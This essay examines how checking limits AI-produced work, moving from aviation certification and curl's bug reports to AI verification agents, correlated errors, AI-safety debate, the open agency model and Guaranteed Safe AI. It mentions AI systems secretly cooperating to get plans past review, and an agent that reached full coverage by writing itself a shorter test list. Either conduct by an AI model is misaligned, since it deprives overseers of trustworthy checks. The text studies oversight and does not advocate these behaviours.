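For level C, one test in which the reversers open is enough. Level B also needs a test in which they stay shut. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. The reversers must open when the aircraft is on the ground and the lever is pulled. They must stay shut if only the first condition changes and the aircraft is in the air, or if only the lever is released. With the aircraft on the ground and the lever released, switching on test mode must open them. Level A therefore needs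 four tests rather than one for each of the eight combinations. For ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests, compared with 1,024 combinations.

The higher levels also require people other than the author to do many more of the checks. A firm can assign its independent reviewers to the flight control software and let the programmers of the reading lights check their own work. If software of two levels shares a computer, the firm has to show that the less critical program cannot interfere with the other, or treat both as critical.

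But somebody has to choose the level by predicting what a failure would do, before most of the checking starts. If they underestimate the harm, the most dangerous part of the aircraft may get one of the lighter checks.

Something similar happened with MCAS, a function of the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly. This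 happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

### Letting the producer check

Boeing did much of the checking of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, and Boeing's engineers know the designs better than any outsider. The FAA therefore authorises some of the company's employees to approve work in its name. Boeing pays these employees, and it also chose them when it developed the MAX.

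According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 authorised Boeing employees, or more than 30 each.

In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several authorised employees knew of the result, but an investigation by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, which reported in September 2020, found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

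Boeing's safety conclusions did not come with proofs that a program could check, so the FAA could confirm them only by repeating much of the work.

A regulator can recheck a random sample of a company's approvals. If company staff approve 1,000 items and ten of the approvals are wrong, rechecking 100 gives about a 65% chance of catching at least one. That is enough to expose general carelessness and may discourage it. But if only one approval is wrong, the chance is 10%, however serious the mistake. To catch a single dangerous fault, the regulator has to choose items by how much harm a mistake could do, and it relies on the company to describe those risks honestly.

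The inquiries disagreed about whether delegation worked overall. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that it was effective and should continue, while the House committee blamed it for much of what went wrong. Congress kept delegation, but a December 2020 law gave the FAA a say in who may act for it and barred the agency from delegating checks of new safety-critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

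The FAA took back final approval of each finished 737 MAX from Boeing in 2019, and of each 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of this work to Boeing, and the two now approve aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch the production line.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

A checker can also try to reduce how much work arrives. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). Daniel Stenberg started the project and still leads it. For years, the project paid a reward to anyone who reported a genuine security vulnerability.

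*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the project handled these reports. Three or four arrived each week. Several members of a seven-person team usually looked at each one, which took between a few hours and several days. Most turned out not to be security problems.

A reward works well when reports take a lot of work to write. A 1% chance of $1,000 is worth $10, which won't tempt anybody to spend a week searching for a flaw but may well tempt someone who can get a plausible report from a chatbot in a minute. Stenberg received reports that cited nonexistent functions and crashes that had never happened.

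The curl project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports to a different website. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *curl security moves again* that the move was a mistake. The project reversed it on 1 March but did not restore the rewards.

Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports have since practically disappeared. It's hard to know how much the end of the bounty contributed, because AI models became much better at finding real flaws in the same months. But in May, Stenberg wrote that reports overall were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2026). About ten new reports arrived each day during one stretch in October, according to Stenberg's weekly letter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

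Better reports also take longer to handle. A maintainer can dismiss an invented crash quickly, but when a report correctly describes an odd malfunction in detail, someone has to work out whether an attacker could exploit the malfunction. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) put this work at hours to days per report. At half a working day each, ten reports a day would occupy five people full time.

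Money was only one reason people sent reports, so curl has turned to other measures. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October people should report all but serious vulnerabilities in public. This lets more volunteers help, though it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The project also limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. It considered rejecting all minor vulnerabilities, but a reporter can appeal to the international system that catalogues them, and somebody else would then list the flaw. Instead, the maintainers have made their criteria for a vulnerability stricter.

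### Limits on submissions

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers that usually haven't yet been through peer review, chose to exclude certain kinds of paper. In October 2025 its computer-science section announced that it would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Volunteer moderators were receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and considered most of them little more than annotated bibliographies. Ordinary research papers were unaffected.

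The rule saves the moderators work because they can apply it without judging whether a review article is good. But journal reviewers are also overworked volunteers, and they now have to read papers that would otherwise have gone straight online. A good article on a fast-moving subject may be out of date by the time they finish.

Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the world's biomedical research, has accepted no more than six applications a year from anyone who leads or co-leads a project. Revised versions of rejected applications count towards the six. In the notice introducing the limit, NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

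The cap has not stopped applications from growing. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 funding round, and more than 35,000 under review for January 2027 even before the small-business deadlines. To cope, most review panels now discuss only 30–35% of applications instead of about half. The middle third can still receive funding, but based on three written reviews without a discussion.

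NIH had expected the limit to affect relatively few researchers, so it was unlikely to reduce the total number of applications by much. A cap of six stops someone from sending 40 applications, but the total can still rise if thousands of people send two instead of one.

Rejections also create more applications. The pseudonymous reviewer DrugMonkey writes in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026) that the success rate fell from about 20% to about 13% in the 2025 financial year. The main reason was that NIH paid for several years of a grant at once, which left less money for new ones. Many strong proposals that had been rejected were then resubmitted. If a proposal has an even chance of being resubmitted each time it is rejected, it leads on average to one further review (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1). The number of awards fell again in 2026, according to AAMC's *Tracking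 Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), so more good proposals will probably be resubmitted.

NIH has also proposed a limit on how many research grants one person may hold. It estimates that 10.7% of lead researchers hold three or more (Cobb, 2026, *FASEB Supports NIH Research Project Grant Cap with Key Safeguards*). NIH wants to spread the money more widely, but the limit could also save reviewers' time, because researchers who had reached it would have little reason to apply.

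### Sound work turned away

Organisations usually find out when they accept faulty work, for example because customers return the chip or an attacker exploits the program. But they rarely hear about the sound work they reject, so they are tempted to keep making the filter stricter.

The harm from rejecting sound work depends on whether something else can replace it. A chip firm with ten sound layouts of the same adder needs only one, so it loses almost nothing by rejecting the other nine. If candidates are easy to generate, the firm should set a very strict test. But each security report may describe a separate flaw, so another report may not make up for a rejected one.

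People often advise Stenberg to ignore reports written with AI. In November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) counts five real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 ordinary bugs. Another report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Curl would have missed 41 genuine faults by ignoring the reports, but Stenberg thinks most of them would rarely affect a real user, and is considering leaving the programme if the findings don't become more serious.

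A ban on reports that involve AI, which that batch alone might justify, would probably have shut out one that led curl to bring forward a release in October. The release fixed a flaw that curl rated "high", only the third since 2021, as Stenberg explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Stenberg says that every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI to some extent. The report of this flaw arrived months after curl had stopped paying for reports.

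Rejection of a grant proposal can force a laboratory to lay off staff or end a young scientist's career, even if the idea eventually gets funded elsewhere. DrugMonkey reports that NIH funded virtually all proposals ranked in the top 4%, whereas the cutoff used to be around 9%. Reviewers probably can't tell reliably which of two such proposals will turn out better. In 2016, Ferric Fang and colleagues found that among NIH grants ranked in the top fifth, review scores predicted later productivity poorly. Ranking the best proposals more carefully would then take up reviewers' time without improving the choice much. Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its small grants by lottery among the sound applications.

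An organisation can estimate how many good designs it is rejecting by running the full test on a random sample of its rejects. Suppose an initial filter has discarded 3,000 protein designs, and a laboratory tests 100 of them. If none binds, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the share of rejects that would bind, so the filter may still have discarded as many as 90 good designs. If ten bind, it has probably discarded about 300.

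## AI systems as checkers

Checking needs to be rationed only while it is scarce, and AI may make it much less scarce. If designing and checking each took half of a 12-month chip project, making both ten times faster would shorten the project to 1.2 months, compared with 6.6 months if only designing sped up. AI checkers can also work in parallel, so a firm with ten times as many designs could run ten times as many checkers. They are inexpensive too. One agent writes and runs a set of tests for a small design in about 150 seconds for 11 cents.

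The argument that AI checkers add capacity is a good one, but the extra checkers are useful only if they catch real faults, reject little sound work, and don't all miss the same faults.

### How much verification teams use AI

*AI in Functional Verification*, from Siemens' Verification Academy, reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 Wilson survey used AI in verification beyond trials and pilot projects, but only 9.0% called it broadly integrated. They most often used it for debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, poor or missing data, and lack of trust in the results, rather than cost. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI, so the 82.8% figure does not measure the use of language models alone.

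Participants most often reported higher productivity and faster debugging, but these are impressions, not measured times. In 2023 the vendor Synopsys quoted its customer Renesas as having achieved up to a tenfold improvement in reducing gaps in functional coverage and up to 30% higher verification productivity. These are best cases that Synopsys chose to publicise. Even at face value, a 30% productivity gain would shorten six months of checking only to about 4.6 months.

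### Agents that write and run tests

Academic studies of verification agents report coverage and bugs but rarely compare an agent's speed with an engineer's. *UCAgent* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a block's specification, lists the situations to cover, writes the tests and runs them. It works through 31 stages, and a program checks the output of each stage before the agent may continue. *AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in which coverage gaps from one round guide the tests in the next.

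| | UCAgent | AgentDV |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | six, from 268 to 155,408 lines | nine, from 323 to 27,591 lines |
| Baseline | none outside the system | one prompt to the same model, which gave no usable tests |
| Time per design | 40 to 180 minutes | about 150 seconds with the best model |
| Average code coverage, by model | 75–86% | 65–75% of lines |
| New bugs | three | not reported |

The three bugs UCAgent found involved special values in 16-bit formats, in a floating-point adder that nobody had verified before. It finished the largest design, which translates memory addresses, only after engineers helped, and the work then took eight hours. GPT-5 consistently reached 100% functional coverage, but it had written the list of situations to test itself. A shorter list is easier to complete, and GPT-5's lists averaged 73 entries, against 137 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

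AgentDV's main result is that, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an average of 80.9% of its runnable tests pass on RTL assumed to be correct. A test that fails on correct RTL raises a false alarm, so the pass rate measures how often the tests do this, not how many bugs they would catch. The tests also covered only 37% of the lines in a small encryption circuit. They read and wrote its registers but never ran a complete encryption with a key and a message.

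Tests can also run without checking anything. *Why Your LLM-Generated Testbench Compiles But Doesn't Verify* (Kumar, 2026) describes an AI-written testbench of about 25 files for a circuit that connects two kinds of bus. An automatic loop repaired all 37 compilation errors, but the simulation then hung and made no comparisons. Kumar, a verification engineer at Arm, counted eight kinds of mistake, only one of which the compiler could detect. After experts rewrote eight of the files, 30 random transfers exposed a previously unknown bug. This is a single case, but it shows that an AI draft can be useful even when it needs a lot of repair.

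AI may help sooner with debugging, which takes up more of verification engineers' time than any other task. In *Back to the Future*, Yang, Lobov and Karpati (2026) converted recordings of simulated signals into a database that an AI agent can search. The agent answered 95% of 150 questions correctly, but Yang and colleagues wrote the questions themselves, and many were simple look-ups, such as when a signal first took a certain value.

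### Faults caught and false alarms

An AI reviewer can also read a design without running it. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on 114 pairs of short RTL modules, showing them one module at a time. Both modules in a pair had the same specification, but one was correct and the other had a bug, usually a real mistake by an AI code generator. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules.

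If 100 of a firm's 1,000 modules have bugs, GPT-4.1, the worst of these models, would flag about 98 of the buggy modules and 529 sound ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 would flag about 97 buggy modules and only 16 sound ones. Engineers would soon stop reading GPT-4.1's warnings. Models often rejected sound code because they misapplied a rule of the language or invented a requirement. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason before giving its verdict raised its accuracy from 70% to 86%. But Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts increased false rejections, so a team has to test its own prompt.

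*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found almost the opposite pattern. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 AI-written repairs to the web framework Django. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter criteria. The models accepted 45–78% of the wrong repairs, depending on the model and its effort setting. Under most settings, they rejected only about 6–11% of the correct ones.

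The most likely explanation is that the reviewers faced different kinds of bugs. Mahmud's buggy modules all failed ordinary tests, whereas the wrong repairs had already passed them. A reviewer that catches 97% of bugs in untested code may therefore catch only half of those that remain after testing, which are the bugs a firm needs it to find. The two studies also used different code, so the comparison is loose. Shen and colleagues, who make a code-review tool, add that for 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checks, so some of the "missed" faults may not be faults.

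Even a reviewer like this is useful at about 12 cents a review. If one in six incoming repairs is wrong, the best setting would raise the share of accepted repairs that are correct from 83% to 91%.

Results from everyday projects are less encouraging. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a reviewer finds most faults and raises few false alarms. The F1 score was 0.847 on artificial examples and 0.066 on real pull requests. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, a study of 1.02 million pull requests in 207 GitHub projects, links AI agent reviewers to faster decisions but not to better reviews. AI seems more reliable at narrower jobs. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method sorted warnings from conventional bug-finding software into real and false with 93–94% accuracy.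 This method could replace one round of manual review, though its recall was below the 90% that firms expect.

### Independent errors

If one AI reviewer misses half of the remaining faults, a firm might add a second. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers' errors are independent, meaning that a fault missed by the first is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. In general:

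chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, 1% of faults get past both (0.1 × 0.1), or 10 in every 1,000. If the second checker misses half of the faults the first missed, 5% get past both (0.1 × 0.5), or 50 in every 1,000.

Adding more AI checkers may not help if they miss the same faults. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each faulty piece of work its own chance of getting past a check. Suppose every model in a family misses the same 5% of faults, and each model also misses about 5.3% of the remaining faults at random. Each model misses 10% of faults overall, two together miss 5.3%, and ten together miss 5.0%. Ten fully independent checkers with the same 10% miss rate would together miss one fault in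 ten billion.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment on 27 programs written by students at two American universities. The students worked from the same specification without discussing it with one another. Each program decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson compared its answers with those of a reference program on a million more.

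Most of the programs were very reliable, and several never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The programmers had struggled with the same few geometric calculations.

In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the original specification, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115.

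Many of the programs shared one geometric mistake. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (5, 1) and (10, 0), the circle through the points has a radius of 13, while the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5. The mistake appeared in all three languages, so changing the language did not prevent it.

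Majority voting still helped because it removed mistakes that only one of the three programs made, though mistakes shared by at least two remained. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a vote among three programs failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst trio failed on 419.

### Shared errors among language models

Ron and colleagues tested only one problem, but broader studies have found similar results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Taking the majority vote of five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share was below 30%.

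Models also often choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

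In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so the vote often discarded a correct answer.

A model may be an especially poor checker of its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that, on questions about medical images, models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even though they were not told who had written them. This is a reason to use a reviewer from a different company, but it is hard to tell whether such a reviewer helps because it is different or because it is better. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in AI-written code and documents. Two reviews by the model that had written the material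 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models.

### One misreading in the design and its tests

Shared errors do the most harm when the same model writes both a design and its tests. For example, dividing −2³¹ by −1 gives 2³¹, which is one more than the largest signed integer that fits in a 32-bit RISC-V register. The RISC-V specification requires the processor to return −2³¹, but a model might reasonably but wrongly assume that it should return the largest number that fits, 2³¹ − 1. If the model makes this assumption in both the design and the tests, the tests won't catch the error.

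An AI agent with this belief would build a divider that returns 2³¹ − 1, then write a reference model that does the same. It might recognise the case as awkward and add a test for it. The test would pass and the coverage report would mark the case as covered, even though the divider was wrong.

One of the models in the UCAgent study, Qwen3-Coder-Plus, repeatedly got the expected result for this case wrong, although the specification states it explicitly. The divider came from another source and had already been through verification, so the error affected only the tests. When a wrong test fails a correct design, an engineer loses some time investigating. If Qwen3-Coder-Plus had also written the divider, the design might have contained the same error, and the test would then have passed.

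### Making checks more independent

Adding a different method of checking seems to help more than repeating the same one. Mahmud had three models review each module five times, and 93–94% of the modules got the same verdict every time. A vote of models from three companies did no better than the best single model. By contrast, AI reviewers in the study by Shen and colleagues caught as many as 55% of the wrong repairs that had passed the tests. G-QED likewise found bugs in accelerators that had passed conventional sign-off.

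Disagreements between checkers can also be used to choose which answers need further checking. In the Colombian test, a firm that sent every question with any disagreement to a lawyer would have accepted a unanimous wrong answer on at most 1.6% of questions, compared with 15.7% wrong if it had used voting on the same answers. But the lawyer might have to read a large share of the questions. For RTL, Mahmud suggests settling disagreements by simulation, which costs less than human review.

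Separately written requirements can keep a designer's misreading out of the tests. AgentDV takes each register's expected value from the design's official register map rather than from the language model, so the model can't invent a register or its starting value. Goli and colleagues did not measure how much this contributed to their results. The map also isn't fully independent of the design. OpenTitan, the project behind four of their designs, generates much of its register RTL from the same map, so a mistake in the map would appear in both the design and the tests. Kumar recommends writing timing rules as numbers in fixed fields, such as "data arrives one cycle after the address", so that a model has less to interpret. This would prevent some misreadings, but a wrong number would make both the design and the tests wrong.

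The producer should also be unable to change the acceptance criteria, as Zihao Wang proposes for the assumptions behind a proof. UCAgent enforces this at each stage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the checks 67 times while writing tests for a serial port, and had to correct its work each time before continuing. But fixed criteria can be too weak. Shen and colleagues used repairs from coding agents that were graded by tests the agents did not control. Stronger tests rejected 18.6% of the repairs that had passed.

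### Debate

All these remedies require someone who can recognise a correct answer or a real fault. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate for questions that are too hard for the judge. Two AI systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute.

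An adder shows why debate could work. One system claims that the adder is correct for every pair of inputs. The other tries to name a pair that gives the wrong sum, which the judge can check with one addition. Longer debates extend this to harder questions by narrowing a large disagreement, step by step, to a small one. Irving and colleagues showed that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time could in theory use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, which includes all of NP and co-NP.

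The main experiments on debate used reading tests. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote passages, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. When weaker language models acted as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. A 2023 experiment at New York University compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with the adviser.

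These judges lacked information more than ability, and a genuine quotation could often settle the question. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as judges. Debate again beat a single adviser. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, as in mathematics and logic questions, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

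Shared errors are also a problem when two copies of a model debate each other. If both get RISC-V division wrong in the same way, neither will point out the mistake. Assigning them opposite answers to defend helps, because one must then look for the best case against the shared error, but someone must first include the right answer among the candidates.

Beth Barnes and Christiano described another objection in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. An argument may have 1,000 steps, one of them flawed, and be so complicated that neither debater can find the mistake. The honest debater may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false. But if they challenge a step at random, they have a one in 1,000 chance of picking the flawed one, so the judge will almost certainly find that the step holds. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because some true conclusions need them.

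If the argument can be written as a formal proof, a proof checker will check all 1,000 steps. For other arguments, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different kind of debate in 2025, in which one system divides a claim into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without locating the mistake if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. A chain of 1,000 steps that fails if any step is wrong may not meet that condition.

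## Plans and research produced by AI

AI systems now also write plans and research papers, which are often much harder to check than chip designs. Chip engineers can usually agree on what a chip should do, and they can compare a simulated design with a reference model before manufacturing begins.

### How plans differ from designs

A plan describes actions for people or machines to take. People may disagree about its goal, or change their behaviour in response to it. Some steps may be impossible to undo, and there may be no reference model to give the right answer. These difficulties vary a great deal from one plan to another:

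| | Database migration | Drug trial protocol | National energy plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | same records in a new structure | find out whether a drug helps, by some chosen measure | a disputed balance of cost, reliability and emissions |
| Reference model | the old database | none for the result | none |
| People's reactions | few | some participants drop out | investors, households and voters all respond |
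| Hard to undo | deleting records | harm to participants | building or closing power stations |
| Time until the outcome is clear | minutes to weeks | months to years | decades |

The database migration is the most like a chip design, because engineers can rehearse it on a copy, run the same queries on the old and new versions, and compare the answers. If an AI agent wrote the migration, a program could do most of the checking.

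A program can also check parts of a trial protocol. Suppose half of patients recover without the drug, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs:

7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385 patients

If a fifth of participants will drop out, the researchers must recruit about 480 per group. But they can't use a calculation to determine whether they are measuring the right outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would save lives. In 1989 a trial that counted deaths found that two of the drugs increased them. If the trial had counted irregular heartbeats instead, the same drugs would have looked successful.

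The goal of an energy plan can change after the government adopts it. In 2010 Germany extended the lives of its nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it decided to close them all by 2022. People's reactions can also disrupt a plan whose goal stays the same. Spain aimed to have about 400 megawatts of solar panels by 2010 and guaranteed a high price for their electricity. Investors installed roughly 2,700 megawatts in 2008 alone, and the government had to cut the price. To catch this problem in advance, a checker would have had to predict how investors would respond as well as check the plan's arithmetic.

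### Whether checking limits economic growth

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will limit how much the whole economy gains from AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. The cost of having AI do a task falls quickly as computing power grows.
2. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on people's time and experience and on how long the outcome takes to appear.
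3. AI can therefore do a growing range of tasks that nobody can afford to check.
4. Firms use the unchecked work anyway, because they keep the gains while other people bear part of the losses.
5. Some of this work has hidden faults and wastes resources, so useful growth depends on how much people can check.

In the model, a firm gives a task to AI if that costs less than paying a person. People check the result if checking costs less than some budget. The "verifiable share" is the share of AI work that meets both conditions. The "measurability gap" is the share of all tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. (The gap can be misleading. If AI can do half of all tasks and people can check only the other half, the gap is zero although nobody can check any of the AI's work.)

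The cost of checking is:

wage × time until the outcome is clear ÷ checker's experience

The formula includes waiting time because whoever approves the work remains responsible until the outcome is clear. With a wage of $100 an hour and an experience score of 2, checking a result costs $50 if it appears after an hour and about $1.3 million if it takes three years.

The model then calculates the hidden loss:

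(1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × amount of AI labour

Alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the AI's work follows what people intended. If alignment is 0.9 and people can check 60% of the work, 1,000 units of AI labour give 600 useful units and a hidden loss of 40. A society that can tolerate a hidden loss of at most 20 should stop at 500 units of AI labour.

By these formulas, if the verifiable share is fixed, ten times as much AI labour gives ten times as many useful units. Effective labour can grow more slowly because the model combines these units with human oversight, which it treats as a separate input that AI can't replace. If the two have equal weight and oversight stays the same, a hundredfold increase in checked AI work raises effective labour only tenfold, while the hidden loss rises a hundredfold. The losses can therefore eventually exceed the gains, unless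 alignment improves or firms use less AI.

### Whether checking stays tied to people

The second step is the most doubtful. The formula for the cost of checking has no term for computing power, so more computing can't lower that cost directly. When a check becomes automatic, like a unit test in software, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution, so the checking that remains needs people by definition. This makes the premise hard to refute but less informative, because it doesn't show how much work remains.

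Software verification seems to need less human work than it used to. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 455* that AI researchers increasingly have AI systems write the tests and check the code as well. Verification is more automated in mathematics, where proof checkers can confirm millions of lines without a person reading them.

Catalini and colleagues allow for AI checkers, whose cost falls as computing grows. But they assume that AI work drifts from people's intentions much faster when AI does the checking, because the AI doing the work and the AI checking it share blind spots. They don't measure this increase in drift. The repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that shared errors are common, but majority votes among three AI-written programs still failed only about a third as often as single programs.

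The wait for an outcome is a harder limit to overcome, and it has little to do with human capacity. Even a free and perfect checker could not observe this month whether patients will survive for five years. An expert can sometimes predict the outcome instead of waiting, which is why the formula divides by experience. An AI that predicted well would have the same effect.

The model also predicts a shortage of experienced checkers. People learn to check work by doing it, and AI is taking over the routine tasks that juniors used to learn from. If juniors get half as much practice and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves and the cost of checking doubles. In an extension of the model, however, experts' pay rises faster than their experience. If pay is proportional to experience to the power of 1.5, halving experience makes checking about 29% cheaper. The predicted rise in cost therefore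 depends on how pay responds to a shortage, which the model does not specify.

The model assigns no value to unchecked work, but a correct program works even if nobody has reviewed it. The software company that doubled its merged changes with lighter review saw no rise in reversals. The argument is much stronger for work like the energy plan, where automatic checks cover little and a serious fault may stay hidden for years.

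### The open agency model

One way to make better use of scarce human checking is to have AI systems assess plans before people see them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, develops this idea in *The Open Agency Model*. Instead of one AI that sets its own course, an organisation uses many systems with separate jobs:

1. Several AI systems propose different plans.
2. Other systems criticise and compare the plans.
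3. People choose one.
4. Further systems carry it out as a series of limited tasks, each with its own budget and deadline.
5. Other systems monitor the results, and people revise the plan.

For the energy plan, proposing systems might produce 1,000 versions. At a day per version, ministers' advisers would need 1,000 days to study them all, but only five days if the assessing systems cut the list to five. The model therefore depends on plenty of competent AI assessment and a modest amount of human judgment.

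Some alignment researchers object that dividing work among separate AI systems doesn't remove the danger, because either the systems are too weak to do anything important or one of them, probably the planner, is capable enough to be dangerous by itself. Drexler replies that his argument doesn't require weak systems, because a planner that only writes proposals still needs other systems and people to accept them. He adds that secret cooperation between systems would be fragile if they differed from one another, shared no memory and were rewarded for exposing each other's faults.

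Bad plans can pass review even without secret cooperation. If the assessors all underestimate the cost of storing electricity, plans that rely heavily on storage will get the best ratings. The more plans they compare, the more likely the shortlist is to consist of plans that benefit from this mistake. Adding other assessors helps only if they don't make the same mistake.

Another objection is that a rival which lets one AI plan and act could move faster than an organisation that waits for people to choose. The organisation could approve plans for likely emergencies in advance, but it would still be slow in an unforeseen one.

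### Guaranteed Safe AI

A different proposal relies on proof. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, outlined an early version in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, and now considers that draft largely outdated. In 2024 Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out a broader family of methods called "Guaranteed Safe AI". Each method has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings
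- a specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit

Suppose an AI controls an electricity grid. The world model describes the power stations, the lines and the range of possible demand. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The verifier has to prove that the AI's control rules keep it there for every pattern of demand in the range.

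Computers would do most of the checking, and people would focus on the world model and the specification. One good world model of a power grid could be used to check thousands of control plans, so the human work would grow with the number of systems modeled rather than the number of plans. Layout rules save chip engineers work in the same way, because the same rules can be used to check many designs.

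The main objection is that nobody can write an accurate enough world model for most important plans. In April 2025, a cascade of excessive voltages blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. A valid proof that covered only the grid's frequency could have missed this danger. Models of human behaviour are much less accurate than models of grids. A specification such as "cause no serious harm" also needs a mathematical definition of harm.

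Supporters reply that a world model can allow for a wide range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the verifier can prove that the plan is acceptable in all of them. A monitor can also switch to a simple, safe fallback if observations leave that range. This is a good answer for a grid controller with a safe fallback but a weaker one for a national energy plan, because no plan might be acceptable across a range wide enough to include every plausible reaction of investors and voters.

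### Epoch's test of AI research

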